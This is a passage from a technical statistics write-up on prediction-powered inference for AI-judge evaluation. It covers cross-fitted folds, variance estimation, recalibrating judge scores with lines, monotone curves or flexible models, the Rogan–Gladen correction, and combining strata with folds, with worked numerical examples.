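Suppose the company's judge is a linear regression of the human verdict on ten features of the transcript, with an error variance of 0.2. Then $v$ is about $10 \times 0.2$ divided by the number of training labels, which gives these values of $\sqrt{Kv}$:

| Human labels | Ten folds | One fold per label |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
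| 4,000 | 0.07 | 1.41 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

With ten folds, the condition holds. Regularisation, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, makes the regression even more stable. It also moves the average model away from the best predictor, but this affects only the interval's width. With extreme regularisation, each judge predicts the average label of its training folds for every transcript, so $v$ is zero and the estimate is the human average.

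With leave-one-out folds, $K$ grows as fast as $v$ shrinks, so the bound never falls. Zrnic and Candès warn that their condition may fail here. The interval may still be valid, because the bound assumes that all the folds err together. Bayle and colleagues' results for cross-validation cover leave-one-out folds, provided that one training item can't change the result too much. Fava (2026), in *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, writes this condition as $n\gamma_n \to 0$, where $\gamma_n$ is the mean squared change in an item's standardised score when one training item changes. Changing one of $n$ items moves a regression's predictions by roughly $1/n$, so $\gamma_n$ is roughly $1/n^2$ and $n\gamma_n$ goes to zero. Leave-one-out folds are therefore probably safe for a simple regression, although these theorems are about the performance of fitted models, not a mean corrected by PPI.

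A fine-tuned network's results can vary with the random seed used in training, even when the labels are the same. Suppose two judges that differ only in their seeds disagree on 10% of yes/no verdicts. Then $v$ is about 0.05 from the seeds alone, $\sqrt{Kv}$ is 0.71 with ten folds, and more labels may not reduce either. The stability condition fails, but the interval may still be about right. If each fold uses an independent seed, the errors due to seeds are uncorrelated across folds and add about 0.05 to the per-label variance. The held-out differences already include this variation because each comes from a single trained judge.

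Sensitivity to individual labels is a more serious problem than sensitivity to the seed, because the folds' judges share most of their labels. Averaging the scores of three seeds in each fold would cut the seed's contribution from 0.05 to 0.017, but it would require three times as much training and would not reduce the effect of an influential label.

The theorem also excludes a judge whose errors vanish as the sample grows, since $\bar\sigma_\Delta^2$ would then shrink to zero and the dependence between folds might not be negligible by comparison. Fava's simulations show how this can happen in model comparison. They compared a fitted model's squared error with that of a simple average when the features had no predictive value. As the two predictors converge, the difference between them is reduced to little more than training noise. With two folds and 1,000 or 2,000 items, nominal 95% intervals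 that ignored the correlation between folds had coverage of 85.5% to 92.8%. Estimating the correlation raised coverage to between 94.2% and 95.8%, but required 1,000 additional model fits per dataset. Human verdicts on AI outputs usually vary unpredictably enough for the company to avoid this problem.

### How many folds to use

More folds give each judge more training data but require more training runs. Ye and colleagues fitted an error curve to wine reviews, and the table applies that curve to the company's 400 labels.

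| Folds | Labels per judge | Training runs | Error variance relative to ten folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2 | +9.0% |
| 5 | 320 | 5 | +1.7% |
| 10 | 360 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 380 | 20 | −0.7% |
| 400 | 399 | 400 | −1.4% |

Using five folds takes half as many fine-tuning runs as using ten and gives nearly as good results. *MEC* (2026), which proposes a related estimator of a mean, also reports negligible differences between five and ten folds in simulations. Cross-fitted PPI generally kept its nominal coverage with either number, while PPI without sample splitting fell below it. Five folds seem a sensible default for a judge that is expensive to fine-tune.

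### Estimating the variance

The formula for the interval involves the average model, which the company cannot observe. Zrnic and Candès approximate it with a bootstrap. The evaluator:

1. draws $n-n/K$ labelled items at random and trains a judge on them in the same way as for the folds;
2. scores the labelled items outside that draw and records the human-minus-judge differences;
3. scores the pool with the same judge;
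4. repeats these steps $B$ times;
5. averages the $B$ scores for each pool item and uses the variance of those averages as $\hat\sigma^2$;
6. combines all the recorded differences and uses their variance as $\hat\sigma_\Delta^2$.

The 95% interval is then $\hat\theta_{\text{CP}} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma_\Delta^2/n+\hat\sigma^2/N}$.

In their simulations, Zrnic and Candès used ten folds and 30 bootstrap models, so each interval took 40 training runs. With the same settings, the company would fine-tune 40 judges, and scoring the whole pool with the 30 bootstrap judges would produce another six million scores. Most of those scores would be unnecessary, because with a pool this large the term $\hat\sigma^2/N$ makes up only about 0.25% of the total variance, and a few thousand transcripts would estimate it well enough.

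By default, the Python library ppi_py estimates the variance with less computation. Its function for the mean takes the human labels, the held-out score for each labelled item, and the $K$ judges' scores for each pool item. It averages the $K$ scores for each pool item, divides the variance of those averages by $N$, and adds the variance of the $n$ held-out differences divided by $n$. The company would have all these numbers after training its ten judges, so it would need no further runs. The function can also accept bootstrap results. It fixes λ at 1, so it does not protect against a judge that has learned nothing.

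Both methods use the errors of individual judges, which vary more than those of the average model when training is unstable. The interval therefore allows for the noise that unstable training adds to the estimate, as long as the folds' errors are uncorrelated. Neither method measures that correlation, and the bootstrap's 30 extra judges do not change this. They give a steadier estimate of how much one difference varies, but would not show that one influential label had shifted hundreds of differences together. The bootstrap therefore does not seem worth the extra training for a fine-tuned judge, although Zrnic and Candès report coverage for the bootstrap version, so their results do not directly test the other method.

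### Doubly robust estimation and learners that need no folds

Cross-prediction closely resembles estimators that statisticians already used for missing data and causal effects. Suppose there are $M$ items in total, $R_i$ is 1 if a person labels item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat\pi(X_i)$ is the estimated probability of that happening, and $\hat m(X_i)$ is a model's prediction of the label. The doubly robust estimate of the mean is

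$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat m(X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right).$$

The doubly robust estimator gets its name because it targets the right value if either $\hat m$ or $\hat\pi$ is correct. In a random audit, every transcript has the same known chance of review, $n/M$, so $\hat\pi$ is correct by design. The formula then reduces essentially to cross-prediction, which is why the average model need not be correct. In most observational studies, the analyst must estimate both functions. The usual theory then requires both models to approach the truth, typically with errors that shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

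Statisticians adopted cross-fitting in this theory to remove the bias from testing a model on its own training data. *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (Balkus, Laith and Hejazi, 2026) traces sample splitting to the 1960s and its use in this kind of estimation to the 1980s. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) combined cross-fitting with flexible models in their work on debiased machine learning. Earlier proofs that allowed data reuse required the model to come from a sufficiently simple class.

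Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, show that some complex models don't need separate folds either, provided the influence of a single training item on the fitted model shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Training on an item's label moves that item's score towards the label. If every score moves by β and the same labels are reused in the rectifier, the rectifier can shift by as much as β. The standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so β has to shrink faster to become negligible. Chen and colleagues show that the requirement is tight with an example where the influence shrinks exactly like $1/\sqrt n$ and the argument fails.

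A regression with ten features meets the condition because each label's influence on its own score is about $10/n$, which becomes small compared with $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows, but a judge that memorises its labels doesn't meet it at any sample size. Chen and colleagues' main example is bagging, which averages many models that each train on a random subset of $m$ items. Each item is used in a share $m/n$ of the models, so bagging meets the condition if $m$ is small compared with $\sqrt n$. With 400 labels, $\sqrt n$ is 20, so each model would have to train on far fewer than 20 labels.

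The result also assumes that the models approach the truth, which cross-prediction does not require. The company would also gain little by dropping the folds, because training on 400 labels instead of 360 would reduce the error variance by about 1.4% on the wine curve.

### Several answers to one prompt

The central limit theorem for cross-prediction assumes that the labelled items are independent draws, but evaluation sets often contain several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the company's 400 labels cover 100 prompts with four answers each, and the judge's errors on answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average error is then $1+3\times0.3=1.9$ times what the usual formula gives, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 84% of the time.

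Salerno, Wu and McCormick (2026), in *Spatially Robust Inference with Predicted and Missing at Random Labels*, study a similar problem in spatial data, where nearby places resemble each other. A standard spatial variance estimate multiplies the deviations of nearby items and adds up the products. Under cross-fitting, items in the same fold also share any error in their fitted models, and the estimate can include this shared error as if it were similarity between neighbours. Salerno and colleagues therefore subtract each fold's average before comparing neighbours, then add a term for the variation between fold averages.

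They tested this on simulated maps, drawing 600 places at a time and labelling a random 20% of them. In the hardest version with random labelling, the map had strong spatial dependence and 5% of each sample came from a single neighbourhood. These are the results for nominal 90% intervals:

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prediction | 81.3% | 0.283 |
| PPI++ | 80.0% | 0.273 |
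| Doubly robust, spatial variance | 86.4% | 0.308 |
| Doubly robust, spatial variance with fold correction | 90.8% | 0.385 |

PPI++'s coverage fell as far short as cross-prediction's did, so the main cause was the clustered sample, not the folds. When Salerno and colleagues drew all the places independently from the same map, cross-prediction had 90% coverage. Clustering is a minor concern for a company that picks its transcripts at random from a huge pool, because it will rarely get two from the same conversation or prompt.

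The evidence for the fold correction itself is weaker. Its stated purpose is to remove an artificial inflation of the standard error, yet it widened the intervals by 25%. On five real datasets, with ten folds and the usual normal multiplier, the corrected intervals had about the same width and coverage as the uncorrected spatial ones. They became clearly wider when Salerno and colleagues used a larger multiplier from the t distribution, so the larger multiplier may explain much of the improvement on those datasets.

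For the company's 100 prompts, keeping all four answers to a prompt in the same fold matters more. Otherwise a judge could train on three answers to a prompt and then score the fourth. If the judge has learned that answers to this prompt usually fail, its held-out errors will be smaller than its errors on new prompts in the pool. The rectifier can then be biased and the interval too narrow, as when the company reuses labels without folds. Salerno and colleagues guard against similar leakage by leaving out training items close to the held-out fold. The company could instead put near-duplicate prompts in the same fold.

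Balkus and colleagues argue that keeping related items in the same fold is usually unnecessary in causal machine learning. They prove that splitting items as if they were independent still removes the bias in large samples, provided that clusters stay small and the fitted models approach the truth. In their simulations, a scheme that kept two overlapping groupings apart did worse than simple random splitting at small sample sizes. But a judge trained on 360 verdicts may be far from the truth, and the proof doesn't cover items that may be perfectly correlated, as verdicts on near-identical answers can be. Keeping each prompt in one fold also doesn't reduce the training data, since each judge is still trained on 90% of the labels.

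The company then needs a variance based on prompts. It can average the four human-minus-judge differences for each prompt and subtract the mean of the prompt's fold, so that a judge's constant upward bias does not count as variation between prompts. It then sums the squares of the 100 results and divides by 90, because it has estimated ten fold means. Dividing that by 100 gives the variance of the rectifier. If the four answers to a prompt nearly always had the same error, the 400 labels would give little more information than 100.

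## Recalibrating an existing judge with the same labels

Many judges already rank answers well and only put the wrong numbers on them. An evaluator can then keep the judge and fit a rule that turns its scores into better predictions of the human label. The possible rules, from least to most fitting, are:

- a single weight λ, as in PPI++;
- a straight line, with a slope and an intercept;
- a monotone curve, which can bend anywhere but never falls as the score rises;
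- a flexible regression, such as a random forest, on the score and other features of the item;
- fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself.

Rules further down the list can correct more kinds of error, but they need more labels.

### Why a better scale narrows the interval

Let $g$ be the rule, so that an item with score $f$ gets the new score $g(f)$. With a large pool, the per-label variance is

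$$\operatorname{Var}(Y-g(f)) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid f)] + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[Y\mid f]-g(f)\bigr).$$

The first term is the disagreement among human labels for items with the same score, which no remapping can reduce. The second term is zero if $g(s)$ is the average human label of items with score $s$, which is what calibration aims for. It is also zero if $g$ is too high by the same amount everywhere.

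A judge can rank items correctly and still have a large second term. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 equally often, and reviewers accept 10%, 20% and 90% of the answers at those scores. A higher score always means a better answer, but a score of 0.8 suggests a decent answer when reviewers reject nine out of ten. With 400 labels and a large pool:

| Rule | Per-label variance | Effective sample size |
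|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.240 | 400 |
| Plain PPI, λ = 1 | 0.193 | 497 |
| Best λ or straight line, slope 4 | 0.133 | 720 |
| Monotone curve | 0.113 | 847 |

The scores span only 0.2 while the acceptance rates span 0.8, so the best line stretches the scores by a factor of four. The line still cannot follow the bend between 0.9 and 1.0. In *Predictions as Surrogates*, Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025) derive how much variance a line adds when there is such a bend. For three equally common, equally spaced scores with average labels $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$, a line leaves $(2\mu_2-\mu_1-\mu_3)^2/18$ more variance than the best curve. Here the difference is 0.02.

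*"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) reports an extreme case in answers to competition mathematics problems. The judge, ArmoRM, ranked the answers very well: the share that were correct rose from 8% in the lowest of twelve score bands to 92% in the highest. Yet its raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.468, whereas scoring every answer 0.5 would have given 0.25. Fitting a two-parameter S-shaped curve to 100 labels reduced the error on the other answers to 0.202.

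### The calibrated estimator

Van der Laan and van der Laan fit $g$ to the labelled items by least squares, then average the new scores over all the items, labelled and unlabelled:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{cal}} = \frac{1}{n+N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(f(X_i)) + \sum_{j=1}^{N} g(f(\tilde X_j))\right).$$

This looks like a judge average without a correction. But if the evaluator can shift $g$ up or down freely, least squares makes the differences $Y_i-g(f(X_i))$ average exactly zero, so adding the rectifier would change nothing. The differences still determine the width of the interval. Writing $c=N/(n+N)$, the squared standard error is

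$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-c\,g(f))}{n}+\frac{c^2\operatorname{Var}(g(f))}{N},$$

with the first variance measured on the labelled items and the second on the unlabelled ones.

If $g$ replaces each score with the average label in its band, the result is the post-stratified human mean, so calibration adds little once an evaluator has stratified finely by score.

With the rectifier written out, the calibrated estimate is a case of augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), the usual name for the doubly robust estimator when labels are missing. Van der Laan and van der Laan show how other PPI methods fit into the same family:

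- Plain PPI with separate samples is AIPW with every score multiplied by $1+n/N$, because it leaves the labelled items out of the judge's average.
- PPI++ is AIPW with a multiplier chosen to minimise the estimated variance.
- Cross-prediction is a cross-fitted form of AIPW. The two match exactly if cross-prediction uses a weight of $N/(n+N)$ instead of 1.

The multiplier in plain PPI can increase the variance when people label much of the data. On the Amazon deforestation data, with 500 labelled sites and 1,096 others, it stretches the scores by 46%, and ordinary AIPW had about 15% lower variance than PPI. The multiplier makes no difference to the company because its judge average already covers all 200,000 transcripts.

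### A straight line

For a straight line with fitted slope $\hat b$, the calibrated estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\theta_{\text{lin}} = \bar Y_n + \frac{N}{n+N}\,\hat b\,\bigl(\bar f_N-\bar f_n\bigr).$$

The intercept cancels, which leaves the PPI++ formula with $\lambda = \hat b N/(n+N)$. The two methods estimate the weight slightly differently because the variance of the scores is computed from only the labelled items when fitting the line, while PPI++ also uses the pool. The resulting estimates differ by the difference between the weights times $\bar f_N - \bar f_n$, which is negligible in large samples.

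The equivalence holds only if λ can take any value. The library ppi_py restricts λ to between 0 and 1, so for the judge with scores of 0.8 to 1.0 it would set λ to 1 and give an effective sample size of 497 instead of 720. Van der Laan and van der Laan compared restricted and unrestricted weights across 30 combinations of dataset and number of labels, using the deforestation, galaxy and census data. The unrestricted weight had lower squared error in 29 of them and performed almost exactly like the straight line.

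Restricting the weights helped Liu and colleagues, but they fitted a separate weight in each narrow bin from a few labels. With one weight for the whole sample, the restriction makes sense only if the judge's scores are on roughly the same scale as the labels.

### A monotone curve

Isotonic regression finds the nondecreasing curve with the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the labelled items by score and merges neighbours whose average labels are in the wrong order. For example, five items with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 might have human labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so those items merge into a block with average 0.5, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. If a new item's score falls between two labelled scores, its value is linearly interpolated from their fitted values.

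Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that in large samples no other nondecreasing rule gives a lower variance. The competing rules include the raw scores, any positive λ, any rising line, and a constant, which amounts to using human labels alone. If the average label really does rise with the score, no rule of any shape based on the score alone does better. (If a judge gives bad answers the higher scores, the evaluator can reverse them first.)

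### Why simple rules need no folds

Using the same labels to fit a rule and to correct it invalidates the proof that the estimate is unbiased. If the rule is a line, the resulting bias is a product of two small errors, as it is for an estimated λ, and shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the standard error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If the rule is a monotone curve, van der Laan and van der Laan show that the error due to reuse shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2/3}$, which is slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

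The interval also comes out too narrow. When least squares fits $p$ parameters to $n$ labels, it understates the residual variance by a fraction of about $p/n$. A line has two parameters, so the understatement is only 4% even with 50 labels. For a curve with ten steps, it is about 2.5% with 400 labels and 20% with 50.

Leaving each item out of the fit that scores it makes the estimate exactly unbiased, but usually did not make it more accurate. In van der Laan and van der Laan's 14 simulated settings, with 20 to 1,200 labels, it reduced the root-mean-square error of the straight line by at most 2% and improved the monotone curve in only one setting. In the smallest samples, with 20 labels, it raised the coverage of the curve's nominal 95% intervals from 81–87% to 91–93%.

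### Results for lines and curves

In their main simulation, van der Laan and van der Laan used a score that kept the items in order but badly distorted the scale. With 400 labels and 6,400 unlabelled items, the root-mean-square error was 0.0164 to 0.0166 when the score was recalibrated with a line or a monotone curve, and 0.0172 with plain PPI. Plain PPI would need roughly 7% to 10% more labels to match the recalibrated estimates. The calibrated 95% intervals covered the true value only 91.0% to 93.2% of the time.

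They also split three fully labelled datasets at random 500 times for each number of labels. These are the coverage rates with 50 labels:

| Dataset | Nominal coverage | Plain PPI | Straight line | Monotone curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 95% | 93.4% | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| Galaxies | 90% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Census income | 90% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 82.0% |

Calibration accounts for only part of the shortfall. Plain PPI involves no fitting and still fell almost six points short on the census data, probably because a few very high incomes strongly affect an average of 50. With 577 labels, both kinds of calibration had coverage of 89% to 91% on the galaxy and census data.

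Calibration improved precision only modestly on these datasets. With 1,000 census labels, it reduced the variance by about 5% relative to plain PPI. On the galaxy data, where the classifier's scores were already good, it made little difference or slightly increased the variance.

Calibration mattered much more for automatic judges of language-model answers. Van der Laan and van der Laan used PPE, a public benchmark with human preferences between answers and with answers whose correctness is known. The judges included reward models, which developers build to score answers during training and whose scores need not be on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 human-preference labels, plain PPI had an average squared error about 350 times that of human labels alone, mainly because of two judges called Skywork and Athene. Calibration removed almost all of this damage, but the savings relative to using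 human labels alone were small:

| Method | Preferences, 100 labels | Preferences, 400 labels | Correctness, 100 labels | Correctness, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ with restricted λ | 2.7% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Straight line | 3.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Monotone curve | 2.4% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The percentages are average reductions in variance, with any increase counted as zero. They suggest that the scores explained only about 3% of the variation in human preferences on average. Changing the scale of the scores cannot add information they lack. The straight line did best in every column, so the distortion was probably mostly stretching.

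### Flexible recalibration with folds

A rule based on the score alone also can't use what the judge ignores. If reviewers penalise long answers and the judge does not, a regression on both the score and the length would predict their verdicts better. Ji and colleagues allow such regressions in recalibrated PPI, which handles regression coefficients as well as means. The evaluator splits the labels into three folds and then:

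1. makes a first estimate of the target from one fold;
2. uses another fold to train a flexible model that predicts each item's contribution to the estimate from its score and features;
3. uses the remaining fold and the unlabelled pool to choose a weight for the model's predictions and compute a PPI estimate;
4. rotates the folds and averages the three estimates.

For a mean, the model in step 2 predicts the human label, and the first estimate makes no difference. The folds are necessary because a random forest or neural network can memorise labels.

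Ji and colleagues prove that in large samples the resulting estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone, even if the model learns the wrong relation. If the model learns the right one, no other PPI estimate based on the same scores and features has lower variance. With three equal folds, however, each model trains on only a third of the labels. Ji and colleagues note that an evaluator can use more folds and train on most of them.

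They tested the method on five regression problems:

| Target | Source of scores | Recalibration model | Fewer labels than PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and fluid around the lungs | X-ray classifier | Logistic regression | 4–6% |
| Identity mentions and toxicity of comments | Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | Random forest | 5–6% |
| Price and wine ratings | GPT-5.4 nano, five categories | Neural network | 18–22% |
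| Age and income | Model trained only on graduates | Linear regression | 25–26% |
| Hedging and politeness of requests | GPT-4o mini | Linear regression | 3–7% |

The wine test is closest to typical use of a language-model judge. GPT-5.4 nano read each review and chose a category from "very bad" to "very good", but it put most of them in the top two categories, while the critics' ratings ran from 80 to 100. For the same interval width, an evaluator would need 2,744 labels without the model, 2,625 with PPI++, which uses a single weight, and 2,163 with recalibration.

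The X-ray result is less convincing. At the widest interval in the comparison, recalibration needed 4,315 labels, more than the 3,955 needed when using labels alone. The largest saving in the table came from a plain linear regression, so choosing the right features may matter more than using a flexible model.

These tests all used at least about 550 labels. Van der Laan and van der Laan tried recalibrated PPI in their 14 small-sample settings, with either a random forest or a neural network. The random forest beat PPI++ in one setting and the neural network did so in five, but neither beat a smooth monotone curve in any setting. With 50 or more labels, the neural network still had 33% to 42% lower root-mean-square error than human labels alone. With 20 labels, its error was 1.5 times that of human labels alone in the milder setting and 9.7 times in the harsher one. In the worst run, the network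 gave nearly every item the same score, and dividing by the tiny variance of those scores produced a weight of 1,238.

This comparison somewhat disadvantages the flexible models, because the items had no features besides the score and the true relation was monotone. It still shows that the guarantee of doing no worse than human labels alone can fail badly in small samples.

### Yes/no verdicts and misclassification

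For a yes/no verdict, a curve can do no better than a line. Epidemiologists often correct yes/no tests in a different way. They estimate how often the test is right for people with the disease and for people without it, then work back from the share of positive tests. Applied to a judge, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}} = \frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}.$$

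Here $\hat p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, $\hat q_1$ is the share of human-accepted answers that the judge also accepts, and $\hat q_0$ is the share of human-rejected answers that the judge also rejects.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples this estimate has higher variance than plain PPI unless the judge is perfect. The company's judge has $q_0=q_1=0.725$ over code and advice together, so the denominator is 0.45, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimated rates. The per-label variance is 0.985, against 0.275 for plain PPI and 0.199 for PPI++, so the company's 400 labels would give about the same precision as averaging 102 human labels without the judge.

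The Rogan–Gladen estimate does so badly because it doesn't use the number of answers, out of the 400, that the reviewers accepted. Leaving out that number can be an advantage if the labelled answers are not a random sample, for example if the company chose equal numbers of good and bad ones. The estimate then depends on the judge's error rates being the same in the sample and the pool. In a random audit there is no reason to leave the number out.

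The paper's simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI, and all the corrected estimates had close to nominal coverage. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

The paper also estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. These are the results for 90% intervals over 1,000 random splits:

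| Method | Average interval width |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The raw judge average had zero coverage in some cases. The paper does not report intervals from human labels alone, but with 41 to 49 labels and nearly evenly split preferences, they would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing at this sample size, even with the best of the three methods.

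### How many labels each rule needs

| Rule | Folds needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| One weight or a straight line | No | About 100 |
| Monotone curve | No | About 500 |
| Flexible regression on score and features | Yes | About 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Probably thousands |

These figures are rough because the requirement also depends on how informative the scores are. A weight tuned on 100 labels helps only if the correlation between scores and labels exceeds about 0.10, according to Mani and colleagues' threshold. The average judge in the human-preference test was not far above it.

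The figure for the monotone curve reflects how rarely it beat the line. In the detailed results for the deforestation, galaxy and census data, the curve was better only with 500 deforestation labels and 1,000 census labels, and by at most about 2%. An evaluator with fewer labels should use a curve only if they have a specific reason to expect a strong bend, such as a judge that gives nearly every answer one of its top two scores.

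Labels from other evaluations can reduce these requirements, as labels from an earlier audit can reduce those for fine-tuning. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) studies how to learn the rule from related tasks while keeping the inference valid for the task of interest.

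## Using strata and folds together

Even after the company trains its judge on the new labels, the judge will probably still be more accurate on some kinds of transcript than on others. The company can combine cross-fitting with a separate correction for each stratum by drawing the folds inside each stratum.

### The combined estimator

Suppose the company adds a third stratum, translation requests, and buys 200 labels for code, 150 for advice and 50 for translation, in proportion to their shares of the pool. With $K = 5$ folds, it:

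1. divides each stratum's labels at random into five equal parts, and builds fold $k$ from the $k$th part of every stratum;
2. trains judge $f^{(k)}$ on all the labels outside fold $k$, from all three strata;
3. takes the judge's average score over each stratum of the pool and adds the average human-minus-judge difference on that stratum's labels in fold $k$;
4. averages the five results for each stratum and combines the strata with weights $w_h$.

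Writing $I_{hk}$ for the labelled items of stratum $h$ in fold $k$, and $\bar f^{(k)}_{N_h}$ for judge $k$'s average score over the stratum's pool, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\bar f^{(k)}_{N_h} + \frac{K}{n_h}\sum_{i\in I_{hk}}\bigl(Y_i-f^{(k)}(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

| Stratum | Labels | Used to train each judge | Held out to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
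| Code | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Advice | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Translation | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 400 | 320 | 80 |

Only 10 translation labels correct any one judge, but all 50 take part in the correction over the five folds.

The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as cross-prediction, applied within each stratum. Let $\mu_h$ be the stratum's true average label and $m_{hk}$ the average score that judge $k$ would give over the whole stratum. The held-out items are random draws from the stratum and played no part in training the judge, so the bracket has expected value

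$$m_{hk} + (\mu_h - m_{hk}) = \mu_h.$$

This is true for every judge, so the average over judges is also $\mu_h$, and the weighted sum over strata is $E[Y]$. The number of labels in each stratum doesn't have to be proportional to the stratum's size. If the company buys extra labels for advice, advice will be overrepresented in the training data, which may make the judge worse on code but cannot bias the estimate.

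The proof treats the unlabelled pool as a separate sample. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (An, Dagdoug and colleagues, 2026) proves that a slightly different version is exactly unbiased for the mean of a fixed pool. That version divides the whole pool, including the unlabelled items, into folds, and each judge scores only its own fold. The paper also proves that building folds within strata keeps the training and correction samples independent, given the division into folds.

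### Splitting each stratum evenly

If a stratum's labels are divided unevenly among the folds, the two parts of the estimate weight the judges differently. The pool average weights every judge equally, while an ordinary average of the errors weights each judge in proportion to its number of held-out labels.

For example, suppose reviewers accept 80% of the answers in a stratum, and eight of its ten labels fall in one fold and two in the other. The judge for the larger fold trains on two labels from this stratum and gives the stratum's answers an average score of 0.5. The other judge trains on eight and gives them 0.7. The two judges' average score over the pool is therefore 0.6. The expected correction, weighted by each fold's share of the labels, is $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.26$, so the estimate centres on 0.86 instead of 0.80.

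Weighting each judge's pool average by its share of the stratum's held-out labels fixes this. Here that gives $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.54$, and adding 0.26 gives 0.80. The same weights also work when labels do not divide evenly among folds, such as 52 labels in five folds.

Drawing folds without regard to strata makes such imbalances common in small strata. A random fold of 80 from the company's 400 labels would contain 10 translation labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

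Another remedy is to correct each fold separately and weight the results by the folds' shares of the pool. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) uses such weights, which remove the bias but can waste labels. An and colleagues tested two folds that each covered half of the pool, with random forests trained on 200 labels in total. The squared error was 68% of that from human labels alone when the labels were split equally between the folds, but 111% when they were split 80–20, because half of the estimate then depended on a fifth of the labels.

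### The interval and its published proofs

With a fixed judge, the strata give independent estimates. With a shared trained judge, a label from code can change the scores on advice, so the errors of different judges may be correlated across strata. The stability condition for cross-prediction makes this dependence negligible in large samples if it holds inside every stratum. The variance is then approximately

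$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h^2\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}_h(Y-\bar f)}{n_h}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_h(\bar f)}{N_h}\right],$$

where $\bar f$ is again the average model. The company can estimate it from the held-out errors in each stratum. A constant gap between a trained judge and the average model still does no harm, even if it differs between strata.

This formula follows from combining the arguments for StratPPI and cross-prediction, but no published theorem seems to cover exactly this case. Zrnic and Candès prove their cross-prediction theorem for labels without strata, and Fisch and colleagues prove their StratPPI theorem for a fixed judge.

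An and colleagues come closest to covering the combination of strata and folds. They prove a large-sample interval for cross-fitted estimates under general conditions on the sampling design. They verify all of those conditions for simple random sampling but only expect similar results for stratified sampling. Their simulations used simple random samples of 200 to 1,000 items and four kinds of prediction model. The cross-fitted 95% intervals covered the true value 93.0% to 95.8% of the time.

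Stratified experiments pose a closely related problem. An experimenter sees the outcome under treatment only for people assigned to it, much as the company sees a human verdict only for transcripts assigned to review. *Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Covariate Adaptive Randomization* (Rafi, 2023) proves that a cross-fitted estimate can reach the lowest possible large-sample variance in such experiments. The models have to approach the true averages, but not at any particular speed. In Rafi's simulations, using information beyond the strata reduced squared error by 13% overall and by 40% at most.

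Researchers disagree about whether folds must be drawn within strata. *Asymptotic inference with flexible covariate adjustment under rerandomization and stratified rerandomization* (2024) argues that ordinary cross-fitting cannot handle the dependence that stratification creates. It therefore follows Rafi in splitting each stratum and treatment group into roughly equal folds, and proves large-sample results for that design. *Integrating Heterogeneous Information in Randomized Experiments* (2026) also uses Rafi's splitting. But *A General Form of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023) proves large-sample normality with folds drawn at random from the whole sample.

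The worked example suggests why ordinary folds can be good enough in large samples. The bias is the imbalance between folds multiplied by the difference between the judges' average scores, and both factors usually shrink as labels accumulate. With 50 labels in a stratum, neither factor is reliably small, and splitting within strata has no drawback.

### One judge or several

The company could also train a separate judge for each stratum, and the folds would still be valid. An and colleagues point out that separate judges let the relation between features and labels differ freely between strata, but that each judge then has much less training data.

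The error curve that Ye and colleagues fitted to wine reviews gives a rough idea of how much error increases when a judge is trained on fewer labels. If the curve applied here, a judge trained on 40 translation labels would have 42% more error variance than one trained on all 320 labels. The increase would be 16% for advice and 11% for code. A specialised judge would have to make up for this by learning something about its stratum that a shared judge misses.

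Training one judge with the stratum as an additional input is a good compromise when there are few strata. A language model that reads the whole transcript can usually distinguish code from translation without that input, so a shared judge seems the better default for the company.

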